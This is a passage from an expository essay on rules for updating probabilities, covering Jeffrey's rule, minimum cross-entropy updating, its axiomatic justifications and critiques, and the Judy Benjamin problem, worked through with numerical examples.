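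This depends on an odd prior, in which the assistant is as likely to say "it isn't violet" of violet cloth as of green cloth. Most buyers would start out expecting the assistant to tell the truth. Suppose the assistant always tells the truth, and chooses at random between the two remarks if the cloth is blue. Then, given the remark "it isn't violet", green is twice as likely as blue, and the buyer should end up with about 0.533 for green, 0.321 for blue and 0.145 for violet. Neither the minimum cross-entropy rule applied to the colours nor Wagner's rule gives this. So Wagner's condition, like rigidity, has to be judged case by case, and here the judgement depends on how the assistant chooses what to say.

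### Why the order of updates can matter

The result of applying Jeffrey's rule twice, to different partitions, may depend on the order. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, corrects an example of Jeffrey's with four possibilities, which we can think of as kinds of cloth. Looking at the cloth raises the probability of green to 1/2, and touching it sets the probability of wool to 1/2.

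| | Green wool | Green cotton | Blue wool | Blue cotton | Total green | Total wool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| After the look | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Look, then touch | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.196 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Touch, then look | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0.452 |

If the touch comes first, it changes nothing, because wool already had a probability of 1/2. If it comes after the look, it raises the probability of wool from 0.452 to 0.5. Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference if and only if updating the prior on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged. This condition fails here because the look lowers the probability of wool.

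Some philosophers object to Jeffrey's rule for this reason, arguing that the same evidence should lead to the same opinion in whatever order it arrives. The reply goes back to Rudolf Carnap, who pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that the new probabilities for the cells reflect all of the agent's evidence, not only the latest experience. A touch that leaves wool at 1/2 gives the agent no new evidence, while one that raises it from 0.452 to 1/2 is evidence for wool, so the two orders describe different experiences.

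In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field described the same experience in both orders, using ratios of new odds to old. After the look, the odds of wool against cotton are 19 to 23, and the touch makes them even, so it multiplies them by 23/19. If the touch comes first, the same factor raises the probability of wool from 0.5 to about 0.548. The look then multiplies the odds of green against blue by 7/3, as before, and the agent ends up with the probabilities in the "look, then touch" row of the table. Jeffrey had tried to simplify this by carrying over the ratios of new to old probabilities instead of odds. In the example, this makes the probabilities after the touch add up to 441/437, so the agent has to rescale them.

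Field took the factor to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, on this interpretation, an agent who looked repeatedly at the same cloth would approach certainty. Wagner thinks Field's mathematics still works without the interpretation. If the factor measures what the agent learns, a second look from which the agent learns nothing has a factor of 1.

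The minimum cross-entropy rule has the same order effects as Jeffrey's rule because it also takes the final probability as input, rather than the strength of the evidence. The constraints learned on Monday and Tuesday are an example. Imposing both together gives green and wool a probability of 1/2 each, which differs from the result of Field's calculation.

### Pearl's method

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for uncertain evidence is closer to Field's approach. The agent specifies how strongly the evidence favours each possibility and multiplies the prior by these strengths. Jacobs compares it with Jeffrey's rule using the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it, and someone who reads the result in the dark is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is 0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001,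 or about 12%, under Jeffrey's rule and about 3% under Pearl's method.

The difference comes from what "80% sure" means. For Jeffrey, it is the final probability that the test is positive. For Pearl, it is evidence favouring a positive result by 4 to 1. Since only about 6% of results are positive, that evidence should leave the agent about 20% sure that this one is. Putting 20% into Jeffrey's rule also gives 3%. As Chan and Darwiche explain in work that Jacobs quotes, the two methods differ in how the agent specifies the evidence. The order of updates doesn't affect the result in Pearl's method.

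Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct an opinion after a surprise and Pearl's method to improve an opinion with further evidence, but concedes that this advice is vague. The choice also matters for minimum cross-entropy updating, because its constraints always apply to the final probabilities. If the 80% describes only the strength of the evidence, an agent who enters it as a constraint will overestimate the chance of disease by a factor of about four.

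Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, connect Jeffrey's rule to relative entropy in a different way. They give a shorter proof of a theorem that Jacobs discovered, about an agent who observes the frequencies of various results and wants to estimate the hidden causes. According to the theorem, Jeffrey's rule never increases the relative entropy of the observed frequencies to the frequencies the agent predicts. This relative entropy does not measure distance from the prior.

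Suppose a clinic uses the same test on a large group and 80% of the results are positive. An agent who initially estimated that 1% of people had the disease would have predicted about 6% positive results, and the relative entropy of the observed frequencies to this prediction is about 1.78. Jeffrey's rule raises the estimate to about 12%. The agent would then predict about 15% positive results, and the relative entropy falls to about 1.03. Since the prediction still doesn't match the data, the agent can apply the rule again to the same results, and repeated updates bring the estimate towards 88%, at which the agent would predict 80% positive results. In the candlelight example, by contrast, applying the rule again with the same new probabilities would change nothing, because the first update already satisfies the constraint.

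## Arguments that the rule is the only rational one

The square-root rule also agrees with conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule, so anyone who thinks that only minimum cross-entropy updating is rational has to find a requirement that this rule meets and the square-root rule does not. Shore and Johnson proposed four axioms for this purpose in 1980. Earlier writers had mostly argued that relative entropy is the right measure of information, and inferred that agents should minimise it. Shore and Johnson instead asked how a reasonable method of updating would behave. Caticha, who gives a later derivation of the rule in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), regards this change of question as their important contribution.

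### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Shore and Johnson take for granted that the agent updates by minimising some function of Q and P among the distributions that satisfy the constraint. Their axioms restrict what the function can be.

Uniqueness requires the method to give a single answer, which minimising the total absolute change in probability sometimes fails to do. For example, a buyer starts with probabilities of 0.5 for green, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for violet, and the shop then says the cloth is not violet. The buyer has to move violet's 0.2 to the other two colours, and the absolute changes add up to 0.4 however the buyer divides it.

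Invariance under a change of coordinates requires that the answer not depend on how the agent labels the possibilities. On a finite list, this only means that renaming or reordering them makes no difference. The requirement is stronger when the quantity is continuous. An agent who is unsure about the size of a cube can describe it by edge length or by volume, and both descriptions should lead to the same opinion about the cube. Minimising the squared difference between the new and old densities violates this requirement, because switching from length to volume stretches some parts of the range more than others and so changes their weight in the total. Relative entropy satisfies it, because the stretching multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point and leaves their ratio unchanged.

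Subset independence requires an agent to get the same result whether they update the probabilities within a subset separately or as part of the whole distribution. The news that the cloth is not violet does not affect the relative probabilities of green and blue, so the buyer should end with 0.625 for green and 0.375 for blue, the old probabilities conditional on the cloth being one of the two. Least squares, which minimises the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))², adds the same amount to both probabilities and gives 0.6 and 0.4. If the news only sets the probabilities of the cells of a partition, subset independence amounts to rigidity, so anyone who accepts the axiom has already accepted Jeffrey's rule for such news.

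System independence applies to two separate systems, such as two dice, that the prior treats as independent. If the agent learns one constraint on each, updating each system alone and multiplying the results should give the same distribution as updating the joint distribution directly. The earlier example, in which the probabilities of events A and B both move from 0.5 to 0.8, shows what this requirement excludes.

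| Method, from a uniform prior | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cross-entropy | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Least squares | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Square-root rule | 0.659 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.059 |

Only the rule in the first row multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 to get the probability of both events. Least squares would give "neither" a probability of −0.05 if negative probabilities were possible, so it gives 0 instead. This makes the agent certain that at least one of the events will happen, although the news does not imply it. The square-root rule makes each event evidence for the other.

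### How the axioms lead to relative entropy

The first step uses subset independence: how the agent divides a cell's probability among its members cannot depend on what happens outside the cell. The function to be minimised must therefore be equivalent to a sum with one term for each possibility x, where each term depends only on Q(x) and P(x).

Suppose the new information fixes only the total probability of a cell. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one member of the cell to another must not change the sum to first order, so the derivative of the contribution with respect to Q(x) is the same for every member. Subset independence also makes the ratio Q(x)/P(x) the same for every member. Since this must hold for any prior, the derivative can depend only on the ratio, and we can write it as g(Q(x)/P(x)).

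If the news fixes the average of a quantity f, the Lagrange condition is

g( Q(x)/P(x) ) = a + t f(x).

Suppose there are two systems, with possibilities i and j, and a fixed average for each. The right side then has one term that depends on i and another that depends on j, so g of the joint ratio is a sum of the two. But system independence requires the joint ratio itself to be a product, u(i) times v(j), where u and v are the ratios from the separate updates. So g has to turn products into sums:

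g(uv) = (something that depends on u) + (something that depends on v).

The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, plus a constant. Integrating k log( Q(x)/P(x) ) with respect to Q(x) gives k Q(x) log( Q(x)/P(x) ), plus terms whose total is the same for every Q because the probabilities sum to 1. If k is positive, the Q that minimises the sum also minimises D(Q,P).

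In this derivation, only system independence requires g to be a logarithm. Without it, g could be any increasing function, such as g(r) = −1/√r, which gives the square-root rule, or g(r) = r, which gives least squares when the prior is uniform.

### Other sets of axioms

Shore and Johnson start by assuming that the agent minimises something. That assumption is open to question, and Csiszar (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, did without it. Csiszar considered how to choose one vector from all those that satisfy some linear constraints. A few basic postulates imply that the choice minimises a measure of distance from the prior guess. Two further postulates narrow the measure in different ways. One leads to the f-divergences, sums of P(x) h(Q(x)/P(x)) for a convex function h, which include relative entropy and the measure behind the square-root rule. The other leads to the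 Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent at the prior, and which include relative entropy and squared distance.

Relative entropy belongs to both families, and the Monday and Tuesday example shows why someone might want a measure that does. If the prior is uniform and Monday's constraint stays in force on Tuesday, every f-divergence gives a probability of 0.64 that both events occur, because each day's update only rescales the probabilities. If the agent learns both facts at once, minimum cross-entropy still gives 0.64, but the square-root rule gives 0.659, so an agent who uses the square-root rule would hold different opinions depending on whether the facts arrived together or a day apart.

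The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská also avoided assuming that the agent minimises something. They started from an attempt in the 1980s to build a medical expert system, and asked how an agent that knows only some linear constraints on its probabilities should fill in the rest. They wrote down principles they considered common sense and found that maximum entropy was the only method that satisfied them all. In *Common sense and maximum entropy*, Paris (1998) argues that a single principle is enough in this narrow setting.

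One of their requirements is symmetry. If an agent knows only that two propositions are both true with probability 1/3, nothing distinguishes the other three combinations, so each should get 2/9. Another requirement is that an agent should not change its mind on being told something it already believes. Paris defends this in *What You See Is What You Get* (2014). Someone who gives a coin probability 1/2 of landing heads, and is then told that heads is at least as likely as tails, should stay at 1/2. Critics have preferred 3/4, the middle of the remaining range. Paris replies that 3/4 might make sense as an estimate of some true probability, but the agent's 1/2 is a degree of belief, and it already implied the statement. Similarly, if two unfamiliar horses are racing, few people would raise their probability for one of them to 3/4 on acknowledging that it is at least as likely to win as the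 other.

Paris and Vencovská's result is about forming opinions from constraints alone, which corresponds to the rule with a uniform prior. It does not directly apply to an agent revising existing opinions.

Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, starts from a prior and considers news of the form "A is at least as likely as B". Zhao imposes four axioms. Under Stationarity, the agent changes nothing if the prior already agrees with the news. Under Reduction, outcomes common to A and B make no difference to the comparison. Under Exchangeability, the order of two pieces of news doesn't matter if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Under Conservatism, an agent whose prior disagrees with the news moves just enough probability to make A and B equally likely. Zhao proves that these axioms together imply Kullback-Leibler minimisation.

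Zhao's argument resembles the proofs of the minimum cross-entropy rule but does not prove it. Zhao's example is a fair die and the new information that rolling a one is at least as likely as rolling a three, four and five combined.

| | One | Two and six (each) | Three, four and five (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Zhao's conservative rule | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Minimum cross-entropy | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.106 |

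Zhao's agent moves probability from three, four and five to one, and leaves two and six alone. The resulting distribution minimises D(P,Q), which is weighted by the prior. It has a D(Q,P) of about 0.096, compared with about 0.094 for the minimum cross-entropy update. Because D(P,Q) is infinite whenever the news rules out a possibility, Zhao's rule uses conditioning in those cases.

The minimum cross-entropy rule violates Exchangeability, which Zhao calls the key axiom. Suppose an agent who believes a six-sided die is fair learns that one is at least as likely as three, four and five together, and also that three is at least as likely as four and five together. The second comparison only involves outcomes within the group that the first compares with one, so by Zhao's definition the two pieces of news neither reinforce nor contradict each other, and Exchangeability requires the same result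 in either order. Under Zhao's rule, the probability of one is 1/3 in either order. Under minimum cross-entropy, it is about 0.323 if the comparison with one comes first and about 0.314 if it comes second. Someone who finds Exchangeability compelling therefore has a reason to reject minimum cross-entropy.

### The best guaranteed score

Another kind of argument is based on how well the agent's probabilities would do as forecasts. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds using the prior P, so a winning bet on any face of a fair die returns six times the stake. A bettor divides all their money among the faces in proportions q. If the die lands on x, the money multiplies by q(x)/P(x), so over many tosses its growth rate is the average of log(q(x)/P(x)). The bettor knows only that the die averages 4.5, and wants the highest growth rate they can guarantee whichever distribution with that average is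 the true one.

The minimum cross-entropy update Q gives the bettor the highest guaranteed growth rate. By the projection proof, the average of log( Q(x)/P(x) ) is D(Q,P) under every distribution that satisfies the constraint, so the growth rate is the same whichever of them is true. For the die it is 0.178, or about 20% per toss. Any other q guarantees less, because its growth rate is only D(Q,P) − D(Q,q) if the true distribution is Q.

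If the die only ever lands on four and five, equally often, betting by the straight-line distribution from the earlier comparison earns about 33% per toss, and betting by the update earns 20%. If the die lands on one 30% of the time and on six 70% of the time, which also averages 4.5, the straight line loses about 14% per toss, while the update still earns 20%.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, trace the argument back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. They present it for maximum entropy, as a game in which the player announces probabilities q and loses −log q(x) when x occurs. The best q satisfies the constraint, and this is a result rather than an assumption, because the player can announce any distribution. Under broad conditions, the same holds for closed convex sets of distributions in general.

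The argument depends on the logarithmic score. Grünwald and Dawid generalise the argument to other scores, each with its own version of entropy. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the safest forecast from a uniform starting point is the least-squares one, which gives 0.60 rather than 0.64 for the two events. The logarithmic score is the natural choice for betting at fixed odds or designing short codes, but an agent forming opinions may be doing neither.

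It is also unclear why the agent should prepare for the worst. The prior enters the bet only as the bookmaker's odds. If the bettor thinks that a die which never lands on two, three, four or five is very unlikely, that opinion has no effect on the calculation, though it might well justify betting by the straight line. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether their result justifies maximum entropy, and they note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems.

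### Does consistency require independence?

The most important objection to the axioms comes from the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink, who argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) that the uniqueness proofs either contain mistakes or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The problem is system independence, which Shore and Johnson describe as a demand for consistency between two ways of doing the same calculation. Their proof, though, requires the joint posterior to be a product whenever the constraints concern the two systems separately. But constraints can omit a connection between two systems without implying that there is none.

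Uffink replaced the axiom with a weaker one and found a whole family of rules that passed. As Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the theorem for a uniform prior, the agent may maximise

( sum over x of Q(x)^s )^(1/(1−s))

for any positive number s. These are the rules that maximise the Rényi entropies, which generalise Shannon's. As s approaches 1 the result is maximum entropy. Least squares has s = 2 and the square-root rule has s = 1/2, so all three rows of the table for A and B come from this family.

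To see why the family passes the weaker test, suppose the agent knows that the two systems are independent and enters this as a constraint too. Only products u(i)v(j) are then admissible, and the sum of their s-th powers is the sum for u times the sum for v. The agent can therefore find the best product by updating each system separately, whatever s is. Relative entropy differs in producing independence even when the agent has not entered it as a constraint.

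Defenders can reply that an agent with a prior already has a view about the connection. If the prior makes A and B independent, the agent holds that learning one would not change the probability of the other. Keeping that opinion when the news does not bear on it seems no more presumptuous than keeping the ratio of green to blue. If A and B are failures of two machines, and the agent suspects that a power cut could stop both, the prior should make the failures positively associated, and the rule will preserve that association.

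The other rules in the family also have the awkward consequence that learning about one die can change the probabilities for another, even when the agent has no information that the dice affect each other. If an agent thinks a die is fair and then learns that it averages 4.5, the square-root rule gives six a probability of about 0.369. If the agent learns the same about a second die and updates on both together, the probability of six on the first die rises to about 0.374. Minimum cross-entropy gives 0.347 in both cases.

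These replies work much better for revising an opinion than for forming one. Someone who uses maximum entropy to choose a first distribution has not judged that A and B are independent. A and B are independent under the uniform distribution only because it is uniform, and in this case Uffink's objection seems correct to me.

Physicists still disagree about this. Jizba and Korbel give an example with two quantum particles, which in simplified form have four joint states. One state scores 1, another −1 and the others 0, and only the average score, 0.45, is known. Maximum entropy gives the state that scores 1 a probability of about 0.526. Any value above 0.5 implies that the particles are entangled, meaning that no mixture of separately prepared particles could behave as they do. Yet some unentangled states also have an average of 0.45, and the member of the family with s = 2 selects one, in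 which that probability is 0.475. Jizba and Korbel conclude that maximum entropy can imply entanglement that the data do not require. That is true, but the data are consistent with any probability from 0.45 to 0.725, so any rule that picks one number goes beyond them. The example counts against maximum entropy mainly for someone who thinks falsely reporting entanglement is worse than missing it.

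*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends Uffink's family instead of the Shannon form for studying strongly correlated systems. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018), however, argues that the wider family adds information that is not in the data. Caticha makes independence a design requirement, arguing that science could not proceed if scientists had to consider everything at once.

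### Does the answer depend on the list of possibilities?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that the probabilities maximum entropy assigns can change with the way the agent divides up the possibilities. In his example, which Paris discusses, an agent who knows nothing special about a die lists its six faces and gives each 1/6. The agent could instead classify each roll by the score on top and by whether that score is less than, equal to or greater than the total on the side faces an observer can see. Only 14 combinations are possible, so maximum entropy gives each 1/14. Only one of them has a one on top, so the probability of rolling a one falls from 1/6 to 1/14.

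Paris answers that the longer list leaves out the symmetry of the die, which the agent knows. If an agent knew only that a solid with 14 faces would land on one of them, 1/14 for each face would be right, and nobody would think of dividing the faces into six unequal groups and giving each group 1/6. Maximum entropy uses only the constraints, so they have to include everything relevant that the agent knows.

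A fixed prior removes much of the problem for updating. Suppose the agent has given the 14 views probabilities that add up to 1/6 for each face, and then learns that the average score is 4.5. The constraint concerns only the faces, so, as with Jeffrey's rule, the agent keeps the probabilities of the views given each face. The faces get the same probabilities as if the agent had considered only the faces, with 0.347 for six. An agent who started with 1/14 for each view would get about 0.331 for six, because that agent started with a different opinion about the die.

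The protection requires that the longer list give the old possibilities the same total probabilities as the shorter one, and that the constraint not distinguish between the new entries that make up an old one. The second condition can fail if the longer list also includes things the agent might have heard and the news is evidence about those.

A fixed prior also doesn't help an agent who has no prior yet. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, show that dependence on the description is not unique to maximum entropy. They prove that a method that never depends on how the agent describes the situation, and that ignores irrelevant information, supports essentially only the conclusions that follow from the constraints. For A and B, such a method could give only the range from 0.6 to 0.8. They also prove that it cannot include even a weak default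 assumption of independence, so an agent who wants 0.64 has to accept some dependence on how the possibilities are listed.

### The constraint as everything the agent has learned

Before any axioms are introduced, the theorems in this section all assume that an updating method takes only a prior and a constraint and returns a posterior. Two agents with the same prior who accept the same constraint must therefore end with the same posterior, however they came to accept it. This substantial assumption amounts to saying that the constraint is all the agent has learned, or at least all that matters.

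Paris makes it an explicit condition that the constraints include everything the agent knows. He concedes that this is a serious difficulty in everyday use, because nobody can write down everything they know, and he has only a "gut feeling" that facts about his dog are irrelevant to a die. The coin example shows how easily the condition can fail. One agent accepts that heads is at least as likely as tails because the coin looks symmetrical. Another accepts it because a friend has tossed the coin a thousand times, seen 750 heads, and summed up the result cautiously. Both started with a probability of 1/2 for heads, and the rule leaves both there. If the friend mentions the 750 heads, the second agent should include them in the constraints. If not, the agent still knows that the friend made the remark, and might reasonably wonder why.

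Zhao gives probably the best reason for ignoring what else the informant might have said. To take this into account, the agent needs opinions about the alternatives and the circumstances in which the informant would have said them, and often the agent has none. A patient who reads a research paper about their own illness, for example, may have had no idea what results to expect. That patient can at least use a method that needs only the prior and the constraint. But an agent who has even rough opinions about what the informant might have said knows something that the constraint leaves out, and the axioms give no reason to ignore it.

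## Learning a conditional probability: the Judy Benjamin problem

Defenders of minimum cross-entropy updating pointed out that it agrees with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, but both were already in use, so the agreement could not show how the rule behaves on other kinds of information. In 1981 Van Fraassen tested it on one such kind, a new probability for one event given another, and found an example in which it seems to do badly. He thought the rule might be expected to do well with this kind of information, which people get all the time at racetracks. Philosophers have argued about the example ever since.

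Bas van Fraassen based the problem on the film *Private Benjamin* (1980). During war games, the army drops Judy Benjamin's patrol in a swamp, and they are soon lost. Half of the area belongs to her own side, the Blue Army, and half to the Red Army. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. The patrol then radios its own headquarters and describes what it remembers of its movements. The duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether they have strayed into Red territory, but that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are in the Headquarters Company area. Then the radio gives out. The problem is to decide what probability Judy should now give to being in Red territory.

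### Working out the answer

Let q be the reported probability of the headquarters area given Red, and r the new probability of Red, which we have to find. The officer's report does not distinguish between the two Blue areas, so they stay equally likely. As with Jeffrey's rule, the relative entropy splits into a part for the change between Red and Blue and a part for the change within Red:

D(Q,P) = r log 2r + (1 − r) log 2(1 − r) + rK, where K = q log 2q + (1 − q) log 2(1 − q).

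K is the relative entropy of Judy's new opinion about where she is within Red to her old one, which was even. In the candlelight example, the news fixed the probabilities of the cells and left the probabilities within them free. Here the officer has fixed the probabilities within Red, and so K, and left r free. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives log( r/(1 − r) ) + K = 0, so the new odds of Red to Blue are

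r/(1 − r) = exp(−K).

For q = 3/4, K is about 0.131, the same as for changing a fair coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. The odds of Red to Blue fall from 1 to about 0.877, so the probability of Red falls from 0.5 to about 0.467.

Van Fraassen found a way to get the same answer with a pocket calculator. He wrote the constraint as a fixed average, as described earlier. The update then multiplies the probability of the Red headquarters area by 3, leaves the Red Second Company area unchanged, and multiplies Blue by 3 to the power 3/4, or about 2.28, before rescaling. The two halves of Red are multiplied by 2 on average, which is less than Blue's 2.28, so Blue's probability rises.

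| q | K | Red | Red headquarters | Red Second Company | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 0.057 | 0.486 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.514 |
| 3/4 | 0.131 | 0.467 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.409 | 0.368 | 0.041 | 0.591 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |

Some papers print 0.468 for Red at q = 3/4, because they add the rounded figures 0.351 and 0.117. The unrounded total is 0.4673.

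### Why Red always falls

K is a relative entropy, so it is zero if the officer's figure matches what Judy already thought and positive otherwise. Any other figure therefore makes exp(−K) less than 1 and lowers the probability of Red, whichever direction the figure moves. If the officer had said that the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the Second Company area, Red would also have fallen to 0.467. For any prior, the update multiplies the old odds of Red to Blue by exp(−K), with K measured from the previous conditional probability.

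Minimizing D(Q,P) lowers the probability of Red because the formula weights the change within Red by that probability. If Judy left Red at 1/2, the relative entropy would be half of K = 0.131, or 0.0654. Moving Red to 0.467 adds 0.0021 for the change between Red and Blue but saves 0.0043 on the change within Red. Some such shift always reduces the total, because lowering Red by a small amount d adds about 2d² and saves Kd, which is larger when d is small enough.

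Most people think that Red should stay at 1/2, because the officer said he didn't know which territory she was in, and everything else he said was about her position within Red. The Red headquarters area should then get 3/8, the Red Second Company area 1/8, and each Blue area should keep its 1/4. According to Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, van Fraassen informally polled seminar and conference audiences and found that they overwhelmingly gave this answer. Minimum cross-entropy updating gives a different answer, although the relative entropy of the popular one to the prior, 0.0654, is only slightly above the minimum of 0.0633.

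Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking. The surer she becomes that straying into Red would have landed her at the enemy's headquarters, the surer she becomes that she hasn't strayed. If the officer's figure is 7/8, the probability of Blue rises to about 0.58. Grove and Halpern raise a further problem. If Judy knows beforehand that the officer will report odds other than even, but not which odds, should she raise her probability for Blue before he speaks? Every such report would raise it, which the averaging requirement does not allow.

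### The case where q is 1

P. M. Williams, an early defender of the rule, sent van Fraassen a reply while the paper was in press, and van Fraassen added it as a note. Williams considers the case where the officer says that if the patrol is in Red, it is certainly in the headquarters area. Judy then knows that she is not in the Red Second Company area, and she can condition on this because it is an ordinary event. Three equally likely areas remain, two of them Blue, so Blue gets 2/3 and Red 1/3, as in the last row of the table. Anyone who accepts conditioning therefore has to let the officer's report change the probability of Blue in at least this case.

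Keeping Red at 1/2 for every other value of q would make Judy's probability for Red drop from 1/2 to 1/3 when the officer's figure rose from 0.999 to 1, and it is hard to see why so small a difference in the report should matter so much. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of the further justification the rule needed. In 1986, he, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman required any updating rule to agree with conditioning at the two extremes, and by 1987 van Fraassen was calling the popular answer flawed.

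The argument is good evidence that the popular answer can't be right for every q, provided that learning "q is 1" is the same as learning that one area is ruled out. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the table. Continuity requires the probability of Red to approach 1/3 as q approaches 1, but it does not require 0.467 at q = 3/4, or even a drop there. McCutcheon argues in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* that anyone who accepts 1/3 at q = 1 must let the probability of Red rise above 1/2 for some intermediate values of q to satisfy the averaging requirement. The minimum cross-entropy update never raises it above 1/2.

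Grove and Halpern reject the proviso. They take the officer to be reporting his own probabilities. If he gives the Red Second Company area a tiny probability, that may be only because he is nearly sure the patrol is in Blue. Extreme odds within Red don't suggest that he favors Blue, so on their account Judy can keep Blue at 1/2 however close q is to 1.

### Sleeping Beauty

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, defended the answer of 1/3 by comparing the extreme case with the better-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory of Monday in between. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes, not knowing what day it is.

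Some philosophers say Beauty's probability for heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up. Others say 1/3. They can start from four equally likely combinations of a coin result and a day, and note that being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves three. If we replace heads with Red, tails with Blue, Monday with the headquarters area and Tuesday with the Second Company area, we get Judy's problem with q = 1. In both puzzles it is tempting to say that nothing relevant to the original even split has come to light. Bovens concluded that both should have the same solution, 1/3 for Red and 1/3 for heads.

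This gives the minimum cross-entropy rule only limited support, because philosophers still disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, gave an argument meant to refute the answer of 1/2 conclusively, but Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, was responding to a new defence of that answer.

Bovens also came to think that the argument contained a mistake, and co-wrote a reply to it, *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010). The reply follows the statistician Glenn Shafer, who held that someone who hears a true statement should update on having been told it, taking into account what else they might have been told. Suppose Judy asks whether she is in the Red Second Company area and the officer, who knows, says no. He would say the same in each of the other three areas, so conditioning gives Red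 1/3. Judy could also rule out the Second Company area by hearing from an officer who always names one Red area where the patrol isn't, tossing a coin to choose when the patrol is in Blue. He would be certain to name the Second Company area if Judy were at Red headquarters, and would have an even chance of naming it if she were in Blue. Blue started out twice as likely as the Red headquarters area, so the two end up equal and Red stays at 1/2.

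### The wedding at the hotel

The argument from the extreme case also depends on what someone learns from a sentence of the form "if A, then B". Williams's reply treats the sentence as ruling out only the combination of A with not-B, which makes it what logicians call the material conditional. Conditioning on the material conditional never makes A more likely, and it makes A less likely whenever that combination had positive probability and A was not already certain.

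Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, give an example where this is plainly wrong. Sarah and Marian plan to have sundowners, drinks at sunset, at the Westcliff hotel. Sarah thinks it may rain but expects they could still enjoy the view from inside. Marian then learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Sarah should stop expecting sundowners if it rains, but she should not think rain any less likely than before.

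Suppose she had put the chance of rain at 0.3 and the chance of sundowners at 0.9, whether or not it rained. Rain and sundowners together then had probability 0.27. If she conditions on their not both occurring, the probability of rain falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. The minimum cross-entropy rule gives the same figure if the only constraint is that sundowners have probability 0 given rain.

Defenders of the rule can reply, as with the stained cloth, that Sarah should add whatever else she knows as a constraint, including that a wedding booking has nothing to do with the weather. The rule will then keep the probability of rain at 0.3. Douven and Romeijn themselves allow that someone who hears a conditional may learn more than the material conditional. But if Sarah has to add such a constraint, Judy may have to as well, and the rule's agreement with conditioning at q = 1 no longer shows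 that Judy shouldn't.

The probability of the "if" part does not always stay fixed, either. In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, someone has robbed a jeweller and someone, perhaps a different person, has shot him. Kate suspects Henry of the robbery but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, and Kate reasonably becomes less confident that Henry was the robber.

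Whether Judy should change her probability for Red depends on how the officer got his information. Suppose the army tossed a coin to decide whether to send her patrol to Red or Blue, and the officer has found out that every plane sent to Red dropped its passengers over the headquarters area. Then her probability for Red should stay at 1/2. Suppose instead that another patrol searched the Red Second Company area and told him it found nobody. Then her probability for Red should fall to 1/3. In both situations he could truthfully tell Judy that if she is in Red, she is in the headquarters area.

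Strößner and Hahn (2023), in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, explain why the popular answer is so natural. Someone who hears that Jasmine tends to take the bus when it rains learns nothing about the chance of rain, and nobody would have much reason to mention her habit unless rain were a real but uncertain possibility. McNamara (2024), in *Learning ‘If’*, defends the popular answer by treating "if A, then B" as a proposition distinct from the material conditional. Judy can learn this proposition by Jeffrey's rule without changing the probability of A.

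McCutcheon thinks that Douven and Romeijn generalise too far from the wedding example. The officer could also have ruled out the Red Second Company area by saying that if Judy isn't in the Red headquarters area, she is certainly in Blue. If learning a conditional shouldn't change the probability of its "if" part, the Red headquarters area then keeps its probability of 1/4 and Blue rises to 3/4, whereas Blue stays at 1/2 under the original wording. McCutcheon holds that the officer could use either wording in the same circumstances, so the policy gives different answers depending on the phrasing. This is a strong objection to a general policy, but it doesn't apply to cases like Sarah's, where the listener knows why the conditional holds.

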